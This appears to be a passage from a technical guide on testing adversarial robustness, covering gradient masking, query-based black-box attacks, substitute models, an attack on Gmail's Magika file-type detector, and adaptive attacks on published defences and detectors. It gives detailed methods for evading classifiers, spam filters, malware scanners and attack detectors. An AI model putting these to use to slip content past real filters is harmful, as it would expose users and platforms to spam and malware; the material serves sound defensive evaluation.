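|---|---|---|
| Harassment, plain | 90 | 90 |
| Harassment, disguised | 98 | 80 |
| Harmless, plain | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless, same odd spelling | 96 | 7 |

A test containing only harassment would rank filter A first, with 188 of 200 messages blocked against 170. The last row shows that it does this by blocking nearly every message with unusual spelling, including harmless ones. The number of messages it wrongly blocks in a day depends on how common such spelling is among the game's players, which the tester can estimate from a random sample of the game's chat.

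## Searching for attacks without gradients

The Roblox player who got past a chat filter with "n@me" did so by trying again after a failure, without computing anything. An attacker can do the same systematically against any system that answers queries, using each output to decide what to try next. A tester who can compute the model's gradients should try this too, because some defences make gradients useless without making the model harder to fool.

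### When the gradient misleads

The two-pixel classifier from the first section computes $s = 2x_1 - x_2 - 0.5$ and outputs "cat" when $s$ is positive. With a budget of 0.1 per pixel, an attacker could turn the cat at (0.6, 0.5) into (0.5, 0.6), which scores −0.1. Suppose the developer rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before computing the score. A tiny change to a pixel then doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves from the original image. The tester records a failed attack, but rounding doesn't alter (0.5, 0.6), so that image still fools the classifier.

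In gradient masking, a defence leaves attackers without useful gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Under each defence's own threat model, the paper's new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

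The table gives one example of each of the three causes that Athalye and colleagues identified.

| What spoils the gradient | Example | Accuracy the designers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step with no useful derivative | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Randomness in every answer | Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| A very long chain of calculations | PixelDefend, which redraws the image before classifying it | 46% | 9% |

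Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become six ones and four zeros, which causes the same problem as rounding. The attack passed the image through the real encoding but used a smooth ramp in place of the steps to compute the derivative. Thermometer encoding seems to have done harm, since the network of Mądry and colleagues, with adversarial training alone, kept 47% accuracy. Against random resizing, the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws, as attackers do when they design a printed patch to work from many camera angles. The designers of random resizing had dismissed such an attack as computationally impossible.

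These attacks repair the gradient, so the tester has to know which step spoils it. Five warning signs from the same paper help a tester to notice that something is wrong:

- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, which Gilmer and colleagues also treat as a sign that the white-box attack is faulty. Images computed on a different model lowered thermometer encoding's accuracy to 67%, while the designers' own white-box attack only lowered it to 80%.
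- An attack that takes one step beats one that takes many. The longer attack has probably got stuck.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some images. Such an attacker could simply replace the cat with a dog.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial inputs where the gradient-based attack found none.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

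Athalye and colleagues caution that these signs may not cover every case, so a defence that shows none of them could still be masking its gradients. An attack that does not use gradients provides a separate check.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

Many systems return a score for each class along with the label. An attacker can then measure the slope that a white-box attacker would compute. The attacker raises one colour value slightly and queries the system, lowers it by the same amount and queries again, and divides the difference in loss by the distance between the two points:

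$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which the attacker calculates from the returned scores, $h$ is the size of the change, and $e_i$ is a vector that changes only the $i$-th colour value. Once the attacker has an estimate for every value, they can proceed as in PGD.

The difficulty is the number of queries. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so estimating the full gradient for a single step with two-sided differences takes 301,056 queries. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) reports that Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, one full gradient takes 2 hours and 47 minutes, and twenty steps take more than two days.

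The usual economy is to change all the values at once in a random direction $u_j$, measure the slope along it, and average over $n$ directions:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{L(x + h u_j) - L(x - h u_j)}{2h}\, u_j$$

Estimating the gradient from 50 directions takes 100 queries, or just over three seconds at Google's limit. The estimate is much noisier, because 50 directions cover very little of a space with 150,528 dimensions. If the loss is roughly linear nearby, a step along the estimate raises it only about $\sqrt{50/150{,}528}$, or 1.8%, as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. But with the queries needed for one full gradient, the attacker can take about 3,000 of these rough steps, adjusting direction after each one and stopping as soon as the label changes.

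Whether the method can get around masking depends on $h$. In the rounding example, $h$ = 0.02 gives a slope of zero, since 0.62 and 0.58 both round to 0.6. With $h$ = 0.06, the first pixel rounds to 0.7 in one query and 0.5 in the other. The score changes by 0.4, and the attacker learns that darkening this pixel lowers the score. A larger $h$ also reduces the effect of noise. If each score carries a random error of about 0.01, the error in the estimated slope is about 7 with $h$ = 0.001 but 0.14 with $h$ = 0.05.

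Estimating the gradient with a wide step doesn't always help. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, point out that many robust training methods create a plateau around each training image, where the scores hardly change in any direction. On a plateau, the estimated gradient is as useless as the computed one. A tester who switches from PGD to estimated gradients therefore no longer needs access to the model's own gradients, but the attack may still fail for the same reason.

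### Random search

Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack, doesn't try to measure a slope. It makes a random change, keeps the change if the scores improve and discards it otherwise. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe the version for an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\epsilon$ as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, choosing at random for each stripe and colour channel whether to add or subtract $\epsilon$.
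2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, set the change across the whole square to either $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$.
3. Query the system and compute the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class.
4. Keep the square if this margin is smaller than the best so far. Stop when the label changes.

The squares shrink during the search. In a 224-pixel image, they go from about 50 pixels a side to 3 over a search of 10,000 queries. Every change uses the full budget, so the attack doesn't waste queries on steps too small to matter. The square shape also helps, because image networks apply small square filters across the picture, and a solid square fills more of these filters than scattered pixels do. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the same number of changed pixels at random, the average number of queries rose from 73 to 339.

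That average of 73 queries comes from testing the attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures against ResNet-50, a standard network with no defence. The attack succeeded on every image the network had classified correctly, with a median of 11 queries. Against VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the opening stripes were usually enough. Just over half of the practitioners in the survey by Grosse and colleagues allow outsiders fewer than 100 queries or none, and a median of 11 suggests that a limit of 99 is less safe than it sounds. However, the perturbation budget was 0.05, about three times the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, and the attack needs scores, which many services don't return.

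Published query averages can also mislead, since researchers usually count only successful attacks. In tests with an $\ell_2$ budget against the network Inception v3, SimBA-DCT averaged 651 queries and Square Attack averaged 1,100. But SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%, so Square Attack's average included many hard images that SimBA-DCT's left out. On the images that all the compared attacks could break, SimBA-DCT averaged 647 queries and Square Attack averaged 352. A tester should report the failure rate beside the average, or count each failure as using the full query limit.

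Random search is most useful to a tester when gradients fail. Andriushchenko and colleagues used $\ell_2$ changes to attack the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had been trained against only $\ell_\infty$ changes. PGD was already known to struggle on this network because of gradient masking. The table shows the network's robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5, with 10,000 queries for each black-box attack.

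| Attack | Access | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one start | White-box | 69.2% |
| PGD, 100 starts | White-box | 36.0% |
| SignHunter | Scores | 94.9% |
| SimBA | Scores | 75.8% |
| Bandits | Scores | 32.4% |
| Square Attack | Scores | 2.4% |

A tester who used only PGD would have reported that the network resists more than a third of attacks, when it resists almost none. The same table shows that a black-box attack is not always a sufficient check, since SignHunter and SimBA both performed worse than PGD. SignHunter tries only extreme combinations of changes, which suit an $\ell_\infty$ budget but are a poor choice for an $\ell_2$ one.

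More computation can sometimes make up for bad gradients. On MNIST, a defence called logit squeezing had a robust accuracy of 70.6% under PGD with one start, but only 5.0% with 10,000 starts. A single run of Square Attack, with up to 20,000 queries, reduced it to 2.6%.

### Following the decision boundary

When a system returns only a label, most small changes to an image leave the label the same, so the attacker can't tell whether a change has helped. Brendel and colleagues solved this with the Boundary Attack, which starts with an image that the system already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves it gradually towards the original picture while keeping the label wrong.

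In each round, the attack first shifts the image in a random direction while keeping its distance from the original the same. If the label is still wrong, the attack takes a small step towards the original and queries the model again. It keeps only moves that leave the label wrong, so the image moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers and gets closer to the original. The attack adjusts the size of the random move so that about half succeed. If far fewer succeed, the move is too long for the local shape of the boundary.

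The results were very good for an attack that never receives a score. On ResNet-50, its typical changes were smaller than those of Carlini and Wagner's well-known gradient-based attack and only slightly larger than those of DeepFool, which also uses gradients. Brendel and colleagues also used it on two commercial models from Clarifai that recognise brands and celebrities. Its weakness is that it needs many queries, partly because it makes little use of the moves it rejects.

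HopSkipJump, the attack that Chen and colleagues designed, uses the rejected moves as well. It repeats three steps:

1. Search along the line between the current wrongly labelled image and the original until it reaches the boundary. Each query halves the remaining gap, so ten queries shrink it about a thousandfold.
2. Query many slightly displaced copies of the image at the boundary, and use their labels to estimate which direction leads away from the correct answer.
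3. Move in that direction, halving the move until the label is wrong, then return to the first step.

The estimate in the second step is

$$\widetilde{\nabla S}(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b$$

where $u_b$ is a random direction of length 1, $\delta$ is the size of the displacement, and $\phi$ is 1 if the displaced copy gets a wrong label and −1 if it gets the right one. Directions that keep the label wrong add to the average, and the others count in reverse. This works only at the boundary. Elsewhere, nearly all the copies would get the same label and the sum would say nothing about direction.

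The next table compares the two attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet pictures. It gives the median of the largest change to any colour value, converted to a 0–255 scale.

| Queries | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67 | 15 | 157 | 84 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 4 | 152 | 56 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 2 | 83 | 23 |

After 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump's changes had shrunk to roughly 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, while the Boundary Attack's were still easy to see. Targeted attacks remained conspicuous even after 20,000 queries. A thief who must pass for a phone's owner therefore faces a much harder search than a visitor who only has to avoid recognition. Later attacks reportedly need even fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024) compares pairs of candidate directions by testing them at an approximate distance to the boundary,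 and in its experiments on six ImageNet networks it was considerably more efficient than four earlier label-only attacks.

A test of HopSkipJump could be unrealistic if the tester feeds unrounded numbers straight into the model, which a user uploading photographs cannot do. The size of each displacement in the attack is the current distance from the original divided by the number of values in the image. For an image with 150,528 values at an $\ell_2$ distance of 10, that is 10/150,528, or about 0.00007 in total, spread over every value. An ordinary image file stores colours in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so saving the displaced copies as ordinary files would usually round them all to the same picture. The attacker could use larger displacements, with some loss of accuracy, and a realistic test should send those through the same upload page that users have.

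### Training a substitute

An attacker can use queries to train a substitute, a model that imitates the target, and then compute a transfer attack on the substitute instead of querying the target for each image. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this to a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. They had uploaded the training data, but MetaMind chose and trained the network and returned only labels.

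In one experiment, the attackers started with 100 digits that they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. They asked the target to label the digits, trained a small network on the answers, and used that network to choose the next queries. For each image $x$ that the target had labelled $y$, they created a new one,

$$x' = x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x F_y(x)\right)$$

where $F_y$ is the substitute's output for class $y$ and $\lambda$ is a step of 0.1. These are directions in which the substitute's answer changes quickly, so the target's labels there say most about where its boundary lies. Choosing points by adding random noise had failed to produce a usable substitute. Each round doubled the collection, and after six rounds it held 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 images.

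The resulting substitute was only 67.00% accurate, compared with 94.97% for the target. But when Papernot and colleagues used it to alter 10,000 test digits by up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the target misclassified 78.72% of them. A substitute that started from 150 genuine MNIST digits was 81.20% accurate, and the target misclassified 84.24% of its adversarial digits. On traffic signs, attacks from a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from substitutes with about 71%. A defender therefore can't assume that an inaccurate substitute will produce weak attacks.

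The attackers made the 6,400 queries only once. Averaged over the 10,000 digits they attacked, that is fewer than one query per image, which no search on individual images can match. They could also have stopped doubling after a few rounds and expanded only a random sample of $\kappa$ images in each later round. With $n$ starting images, $\sigma$ doubling rounds and $\rho$ rounds in total, this takes $n \cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$ queries. For example, 100 starting images, three doubling rounds and three more rounds with samples of 400 take 2,000 queries.

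This method uses the substitute's gradients, so a defence that masks the target's gradients does not stop it as long as the substitute learns a similar boundary. These were easy tests, however, because MNIST digits vary little and the changes to the images were large. Brendel and colleagues noted that nobody had shown the approach to work on more complex images when the attacker had no natural training data.

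### Choosing a method

The following table summarises what each method needs. The query counts come from different targets and budgets, so they indicate only the rough scale.

| Method | Output needed | Queries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score differences | Scores | 301,056 for a full gradient of a 224-pixel image; 100 for a rough one | Noisy or flat scores |
| Square Attack | Scores | Median of 11 on an undefended network | Misled by a lucky score |
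| HopSkipJump | Label | About 5,000 for a small change | Many near-identical queries |
| Substitute | Label | 6,400 once, for handwritten digits | The attack may not transfer |

If the system returns scores and allows a few hundred queries, random search is a good first choice. If the attacker can make many more queries, it is worth adding score differences, which let the attacker estimate a direction instead of guessing one. If the system returns only labels, an attacker with several thousand queries can follow the decision boundary. HopSkipJump uses 100 queries for its first direction estimate alone, so an attacker with fewer needs a transfer attack or good guesses.

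Noise in the model's outputs changes which attacks work best. Square Attack compares each new score with the best one so far. If random variation makes a useless square look excellent, the attack keeps it and then rejects real improvements that don't match its score. HopSkipJump averages over many labels, so a few wrong ones do less damage. The tester can also repeat every query and average the scores, but averaging four repeats only halves the noise and uses four times as many queries. Without this repetition, an attack on a randomised defence may fail because of noise, even if the defence is weak.

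Rate limits give less protection than they seem to. At 1,800 requests a minute, an attacker needs less than six minutes to send the 10,000 queries that Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed. A limit on the total number of queries per account is a greater obstacle, but only if new accounts are hard to get. The system's response to failed queries also matters. About half of the Boundary Attack's sideways moves lead back to the correct label, so a spammer using the method would send thousands of messages that the filter recognises as spam. The attack would fail if the filter closed the account after the tenth such message instead of only returning a label.

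A defender can also try to detect the search for an attack. Stateful query detection keeps a record of earlier queries and flags users who send many similar ones, whereas an ordinary detector judges each input alone. Chen and colleagues mention that a platform might treat such behaviour as fraud. Some methods in the table are much easier to detect this way than others. Successive queries in Square Attack differ by one square, and HopSkipJump's displaced copies are almost identical. Papernot's substitute needed 64 images derived from each original drawing, which is still a pattern, though a less conspicuous one. An attacker who can collect and label data independently can train the substitute without querying the target, so the detector has nothing to record until the finished attack arrives.

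A test of stateful detection must preserve the detector's memory between queries and end an attempt when the account is blocked, unless the threat model allows the attacker to open another. The test should also include ordinary users who send similar pictures, such as someone uploading ten photographs of the same birthday cake, to check whether the detector wrongly flags them. It should include at least one transfer attack as well, because an attacker whose searches are all blocked may still be able to develop the attack on another model and send only the result to the target.

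These limits need not apply when the tester wants to know whether adversarial inputs exist. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack 50 times on each MNIST image with up to 20,000 queries per run, or as many as a million in all. This lowered the robust accuracy of TRADES, a robust network, to 92.58%, compared with 93.33% under the best earlier attack, which was white-box. No outsider would get a million queries per image, but the model's owner can make them for the cost of the electricity. Reporting the success rate at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries shows what an outsider could achieve, and reporting it without a limit tests whether adversarial inputs exist.

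### 576 attacks that all use gradients

A tester might try to avoid these complications by running many gradient-based attacks. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) took eight known attacks apart and recombined their components into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. These cover every combination of four loss functions, three ways of deciding which input values matter most, three norms and four optimisers, each with or without a random start and with or without a change of variables that keeps pixel values within their legal range.

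They ran the attacks on seven datasets, against ordinary and adversarially trained models, and under three threat models that counted computing time as well as the size of the change. They then constructed an ideal attack that matches the best result any of the 576 achieved for a given amount of computing time and change, much as AttackBench does. How well an attack did relative to this ideal depended heavily on the data, the model's training and the threat model. Even the benefit of a single component, such as a particular optimiser, depended on the other components it was combined with. These results are a good reason not to rely on a single attack.

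The number of combinations, 576, is a poor measure of protection from gradient masking, however. All of them are white-box attacks that start from the model's derivatives, so a defence that spoils the derivatives could defeat every one. Sheatsley and colleagues note that their method of comparison would also work for black-box attacks, and that a tester could substitute an approximate derivative, as Athalye and colleagues did. For a defence with a suspicious gradient, adding Square Attack to the original eight attacks would probably be more informative than adding the other 568.

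### A production malware detector

The 2025 study of Gmail's malware detection used several kinds of access to one system, which makes it easier to see what each kind contributed. Gmail uses a small neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file, then passes the file to a scanner for that type. An attacker can try to avoid the PDF malware scanner by making Magika mistake a PDF for something else, so that the file goes to the wrong scanner.

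Google had published Magika as open-source software with the same weights as the copy in Gmail. The researchers, most of them at Google, could therefore compute gradients on their own machines to find which bytes to change, without querying Gmail. In the table, success means that Magika misidentified the file.

| Attack | Source of the gradients | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Any bytes may change | Open-source copy with Gmail's weights | 90% with 5 bytes |
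| The file must still work, seven formats | The same copy | 90% with 13 bytes |
| Transfer from one substitute | A copy retrained with a different random seed | 35% with 10 bytes |
| Transfer to a model that examines secretly chosen parts of the file | Up to 4,096 retrained copies | Above 90% with the most copies |
| Transfer to the final defence | 512 retrained copies | 20% with 50 bytes |
| Search by random changes | None | Not reported |

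The first two rows are white-box attacks on a production system, which is unusual. The fall to 35% in the third row shows how much the attacker gains from having the exact weights, but *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* found that attackers could recover most of this advantage by training more substitute models and fooling them all at once. This required data, and the researchers collected 20 million files.

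In one experiment, the defended model examined secretly chosen parts of each file. The attacker sent it probe files with shifted bytes and used its outputs to narrow down which parts those were, then trained new substitute models based on what it had learned and computed the attack on them. This reduced the computing power needed for a successful attack, so a few queries can help even an attacker who relies mainly on gradients.

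The researchers also tested the whole of Gmail, with permission, by sending a malicious PDF between accounts they controlled, and Gmail delivered it. They had chosen a file that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect, and had removed ".pdf" from its name because Gmail would otherwise have sent it straight to the PDF scanner. They report no success rate for such deliveries, and no result for a PDF with its extension removed but its bytes unchanged. The test therefore shows that the attack can work from end to end, but not how much changing the bytes contributed.

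Google then adopted a defence that scrambles a file's bytes with one round of AES, a standard encryption method, before Magika processes them. The key is secret, so an attacker's substitute models learn from differently scrambled files and their gradients no longer point in a useful direction. The resulting 20% is a large improvement on the earlier rows, but it measures only resistance to transfer attacks. According to the paper, an attacker with access to the model or enough queries could still get past the defence.

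A search without gradients is the obvious next test for this defence, but the paper gives no success rate for one. It does report that enough random changes can cause errors, though some of these errors may be ordinary mistakes by the classifier. A malware author could make many such changes, because most common file formats contain more than 1,000 bytes that can vary without affecting how the file works. The malware author could also email the files to their own account and see which ones arrive, which is a label-only query. The number of attempts possible before Gmail blocked the sender would then matter more than the 50 bytes.

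## Designing an attack for a particular defence

A tester who can read a defence's code can design an attack for it instead of relying on general methods such as PGD or Square Attack. Athalye and colleagues say that testers must design this adaptive attack after the defence has been completely specified. If the designers later change the defence, even just to stop that attack, the new version needs a new attack.

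### From the code to the attack

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen published defences and described the whole process, including attempts that failed. Earlier papers had usually shown only the attack that worked, so readers couldn't see how anyone had found it. The process has roughly seven steps:

1. Reproduce the defence by running the designers' code and checking that it gives the accuracy they reported.
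2. Find the component that does the work, by bypassing one part at a time.
3. State what would make that component fail, as a guess that an experiment could refute.
4. Write an objective (a number for the attack to raise or lower) that targets the component.
5. Start with the simplest attack that uses this objective, usually PGD run through the whole defence.
6. Tune the step size, the number of steps and the number of starts until further changes stop helping.
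7. Inspect the failed attacks, revise the guess and repeat.

The first step, getting the defence to run, can take longer than it sounds. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) selected 211 defence papers with public code but could run the defences from only 46. The others would not run, mostly because of outdated software libraries and missing instructions.

The second step can make a complicated defence easy to attack. One of the thirteen defences ran three networks and combined four terms into a score for each class. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one term differed much between classes, and PGD against that term alone cut accuracy to below 5%.

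Tuning an attack matters more than one might expect. Ensemble Diversity, another of the thirteen, trains several networks to differ in their predictions for the wrong classes, so that an image that fools one is less likely to fool the rest. Its designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.01, but they ran PGD for only ten steps. The table shows the results as Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack.

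| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Designers' settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second attack, which starts from a misclassified image | 5% |
| The second attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

More than three-quarters of the reported robustness disappeared before the testers had changed anything except PGD's settings.

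Failed attacks often point to a fault in the test. The designers of a detector for speech recognition reported that their adaptive attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the distortion, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. Tramèr and colleagues implemented almost the same attack, and it succeeded every time, with a median change of 46 on a scale of 65,536 steps, compared with 41 for a system with no detector. In the test of another detector, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss function and over 32% with another. The usual difference is a few percentage points. The designers' version of PGD had left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient, so it barely changed images that the classifier was confident about.

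### Ten detectors

Many defences don't try to classify adversarial inputs correctly. They add a detector, which flags suspicious inputs so that the system can reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three attackers:

- The zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and attacks only the classifier.
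- The perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything about the detector, including its weights.
- The limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the designers trained it, but has neither its weights nor its exact training data.

Six of the ten detectors were significantly less effective than their designers believed, even against the first attacker, who used a stronger general attack than the designers had tested. The perfect-knowledge attacker defeated all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two made a real difference only on simple data such as handwritten digits.

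Gong and colleagues built a detector by training a second network to distinguish ordinary digits from adversarial ones. It caught 98% of the zero-knowledge attacks on MNIST, but the perfect-knowledge attacker evaded it every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool the classifier without the detector.

### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

An attack on a system with a detector has to meet two conditions at once. Let $f$ be a number that is at most 0 when the classifier gives a wrong answer, for example the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. Let $g$ be at most 0 when the detector stays silent, for example its suspicion score minus the threshold for an alarm. The attack succeeds only if both are at most 0, so the attacker minimises the larger of the two:

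$$\min_{x'} \; \max\big(f(x'), g(x')\big)$$

Suppose the attacker has found three candidate images within the budget.

| Candidate | $f$ | $g$ | $\max(f, g)$ | $f + g$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Wrong label, but the detector raises an alarm |
| B | 0.5 | −3 | 0.5 | −2.5 | No alarm, but the label is right |
| C | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | Wrong label and no alarm |

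Only C succeeds. An attack on $f$ alone selects A because A has the lowest $f$. The detector flags A, so the tester records a failed attack and the defence looks sound, even though C was available.

Adding the two numbers doesn't solve the problem, because the sum is lowest for B, where a very low detector term offsets the classifier still being right. No weight $\lambda$ on the detector's term makes C the lowest, since $f + \lambda g$ is lower for C than for A only if $\lambda$ is above 1.64, and lower for C than for B only if $\lambda$ is below 0.24. An input can lower the sum by going further than one condition requires while failing the other. Tramèr and colleagues call an objective inconsistent if optimising it perfectly can still leave the attack unsuccessful.

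The maximum is consistent, but it can be hard to optimise. Its gradient depends only on the larger term, so an attack may alternate between fooling the classifier and evading the detector, undoing its progress each time. The two terms may also have very different scales. Dividing each by a typical value helps and doesn't change which images count as successes.

Carlini and Wagner dealt with this for Gong's detector by merging the two networks into one classifier with an extra class for "adversarial". With $N$ ordinary classes, classifier scores $Z_F$ and a detector score $Z_D$ that is positive when the detector is suspicious, the merged scores are

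$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & \text{for } i \le N \\ \big(Z_D(x) + 1\big) \cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{for } i = N + 1 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the highest ordinary score is 6, for the digit 3. If the detector's score is 0.5, the extra class gets 1.5 × 6 = 9 and the merged classifier $G$ outputs "adversarial". If the detector's score is −0.5, the extra class gets 3 and $G$ outputs "3". The attacker can then run an existing attack on $G$ with "3" as the target, and any success fools both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner chose this formula because it keeps the scores in a similar range. Their attack balances the size of the change against progress towards the target, and no balance works if the objective varies by several orders of magnitude. They warn that using the most obvious objective often makes a defence look much stronger than it is.

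The attacker can also imitate a harmless input. A detector called The Odds Are Odd, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined, adds random noise to an image and flags it if the class scores shift too much. Its designers claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks at the usual CIFAR-10 budget. PGD tends to make the classifier unusually confident, while attacks that minimise the change leave the image unusually close to the decision boundary. The detector can detect both. Tramèr and colleagues picked an unaltered photograph from another class and changed the attacked image until its scores matched the photograph's. The simplest version of the detector caught 17% of these images. When the attack also averaged over the random noise, the detector caught none.

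### Thirteen defences whose designers had mostly tried adaptive attacks

According to Tramèr and colleagues, nearly all papers on defences tested against adaptive attacks in 2020, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. They studied thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and substantially weakened every one. The table gives three examples, all on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of about 8/255.

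| Defence | Fault in the designers' test | Accuracy reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, which passes on only the strongest signals in each layer | Relied on transfer attacks to get around useless gradients | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes, which combine many yes-or-no classifiers | Rounding errors in the final calculation spoiled the gradient | 57% | Under 5% |
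| Mixup Inference, which blends the input with other images | Averaged several finished attacks instead of averaging the gradient at each step | About 57% | 43.9% |

The last row is less dramatic, but the same network without Mixup Inference scored 42.5%, so the defence added only about one point.

The new attacks used only known techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. We can't estimate from this study what share of all defences would fail, because Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas. However, they did not select defences by result, and they report every one they chose.

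### Asymmetrical adversarial training

Asymmetrical adversarial training, one of the thirteen defences, impressed Tramèr and colleagues so much that they expected it to survive. It gives each class its own detector, trained on adversarial inputs. If the classifier labels an image "dog" but the dog detector doesn't accept it, the system rejects the image. The designers reported 30% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, with thresholds that wrongly reject 5% of ordinary images.

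Their adaptive attack first changed the image until the classifier was wrong. It then raised the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes. This second objective is inconsistent because the highest-scoring detector may not be the one for the class the classifier predicts. For example, the attack might raise the horse detector's score on an image that the classifier labels a dog. The system would still reject the image because it doesn't use the horse detector's score for that label.

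The new attack chooses one wrong class in advance, such as "dog". It pushes the classifier towards "dog" until that label leads by a small margin, then uses the rest of the budget on the dog detector. It repeats this for each of the nine wrong classes, with 100 steps of PGD each, and keeps the best result. Robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. In a second version of the defence, in which the detectors choose the label, a similar attack reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

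Neither figure is zero, so a better attack may exist. Tramèr and colleagues think a much better one is unlikely because the defence shows no sign of gradient masking, and because doubling the steps and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more point.

### ME-Net

ME-Net randomly deletes some of an image's pixels and fills the gaps with estimated values, which is meant to destroy the pattern the attacker added. Similar defences had already failed. ME-Net's designers tested theirs with white-box and black-box attacks and two adaptive attacks of their own. In their strongest test, the CIFAR-10 model kept about 35% accuracy, or about 50% when they combined ME-Net with adversarial training.

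The designers handled the reconstruction step well. It has no useful derivative, so they ran it normally but treated it as leaving the image unchanged when they computed the gradient. However, they did not properly account for the defence's randomness. They computed the gradient at each step for one random set of deleted pixels, but the next step used a different set. Restarting the attack several times did not solve this, because every run followed the same kind of unreliable gradient. Both of their special attacks also did worse than ordinary PGD, which was a sign that neither suited the defence.

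Tramèr and colleagues kept the designers' attack but averaged the gradient over 40 random sets at each step. Accuracy fell from 35% to 15% without adversarial training, and from 50% to 32% with it. With adversarial training alone, the same network keeps more than 40%, so adding ME-Net made it weaker, probably because the designers had trained it on images from their own weak attack. Some of ME-Net's robustness was real, though. The underlying classifier, trained only on reconstructed images, kept about 10% accuracy under attack with the reconstruction step removed, whereas an ordinary network keeps almost none.

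### Purification with diffusion models

ME-Net is an early example of input purification, in which a defence tries to clean an image before classifying it. Most recent purifiers use a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure, the best-known one, adds enough random noise to mask the attacker's pattern and then has the diffusion model remove it. The attacker's gradient must pass back through all the denoising steps. *DiffAttack* (2023) gives three reasons why AutoAttack fails against diffusion purifiers: the gradient vanishes or explodes, storing all the steps takes too much memory, and the noise is different every time.

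*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) noted that most designers had thought it was enough to approximate the purifier's gradient. Estimates of DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 have fallen as tests have improved.

| How the test treated the purifier | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack with estimated gradients (the designers' test) | 70.64% |
| PGD with full gradients, averaged over random noise | 46.84% |
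| The same random noise during the attack and the final test | 16.8% |

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) explains the gap between the last two rows. Averaging over the noise finds a direction that works fairly well against all the random draws, but the system uses only one draw to classify the image, and the best direction for that draw may be quite different. The correlation between the averaged attack and the best attack for a particular draw was only 0.17. In the paper's own test, accuracy was 71.9% under PGD, 59.3% when PGD averaged over the noise, and 23.7% when the attacker knew the noise in advance.

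The remaining 23.7% is real protection. With the noise held fixed, the diffusion model shrinks the differences between similar images to about a quarter of their size, so an attacker's small changes have less effect. The purified image was typically more than three times as far from the original as the attacked image had been, so the model doesn't restore the original picture, although its designers had suggested that it does.

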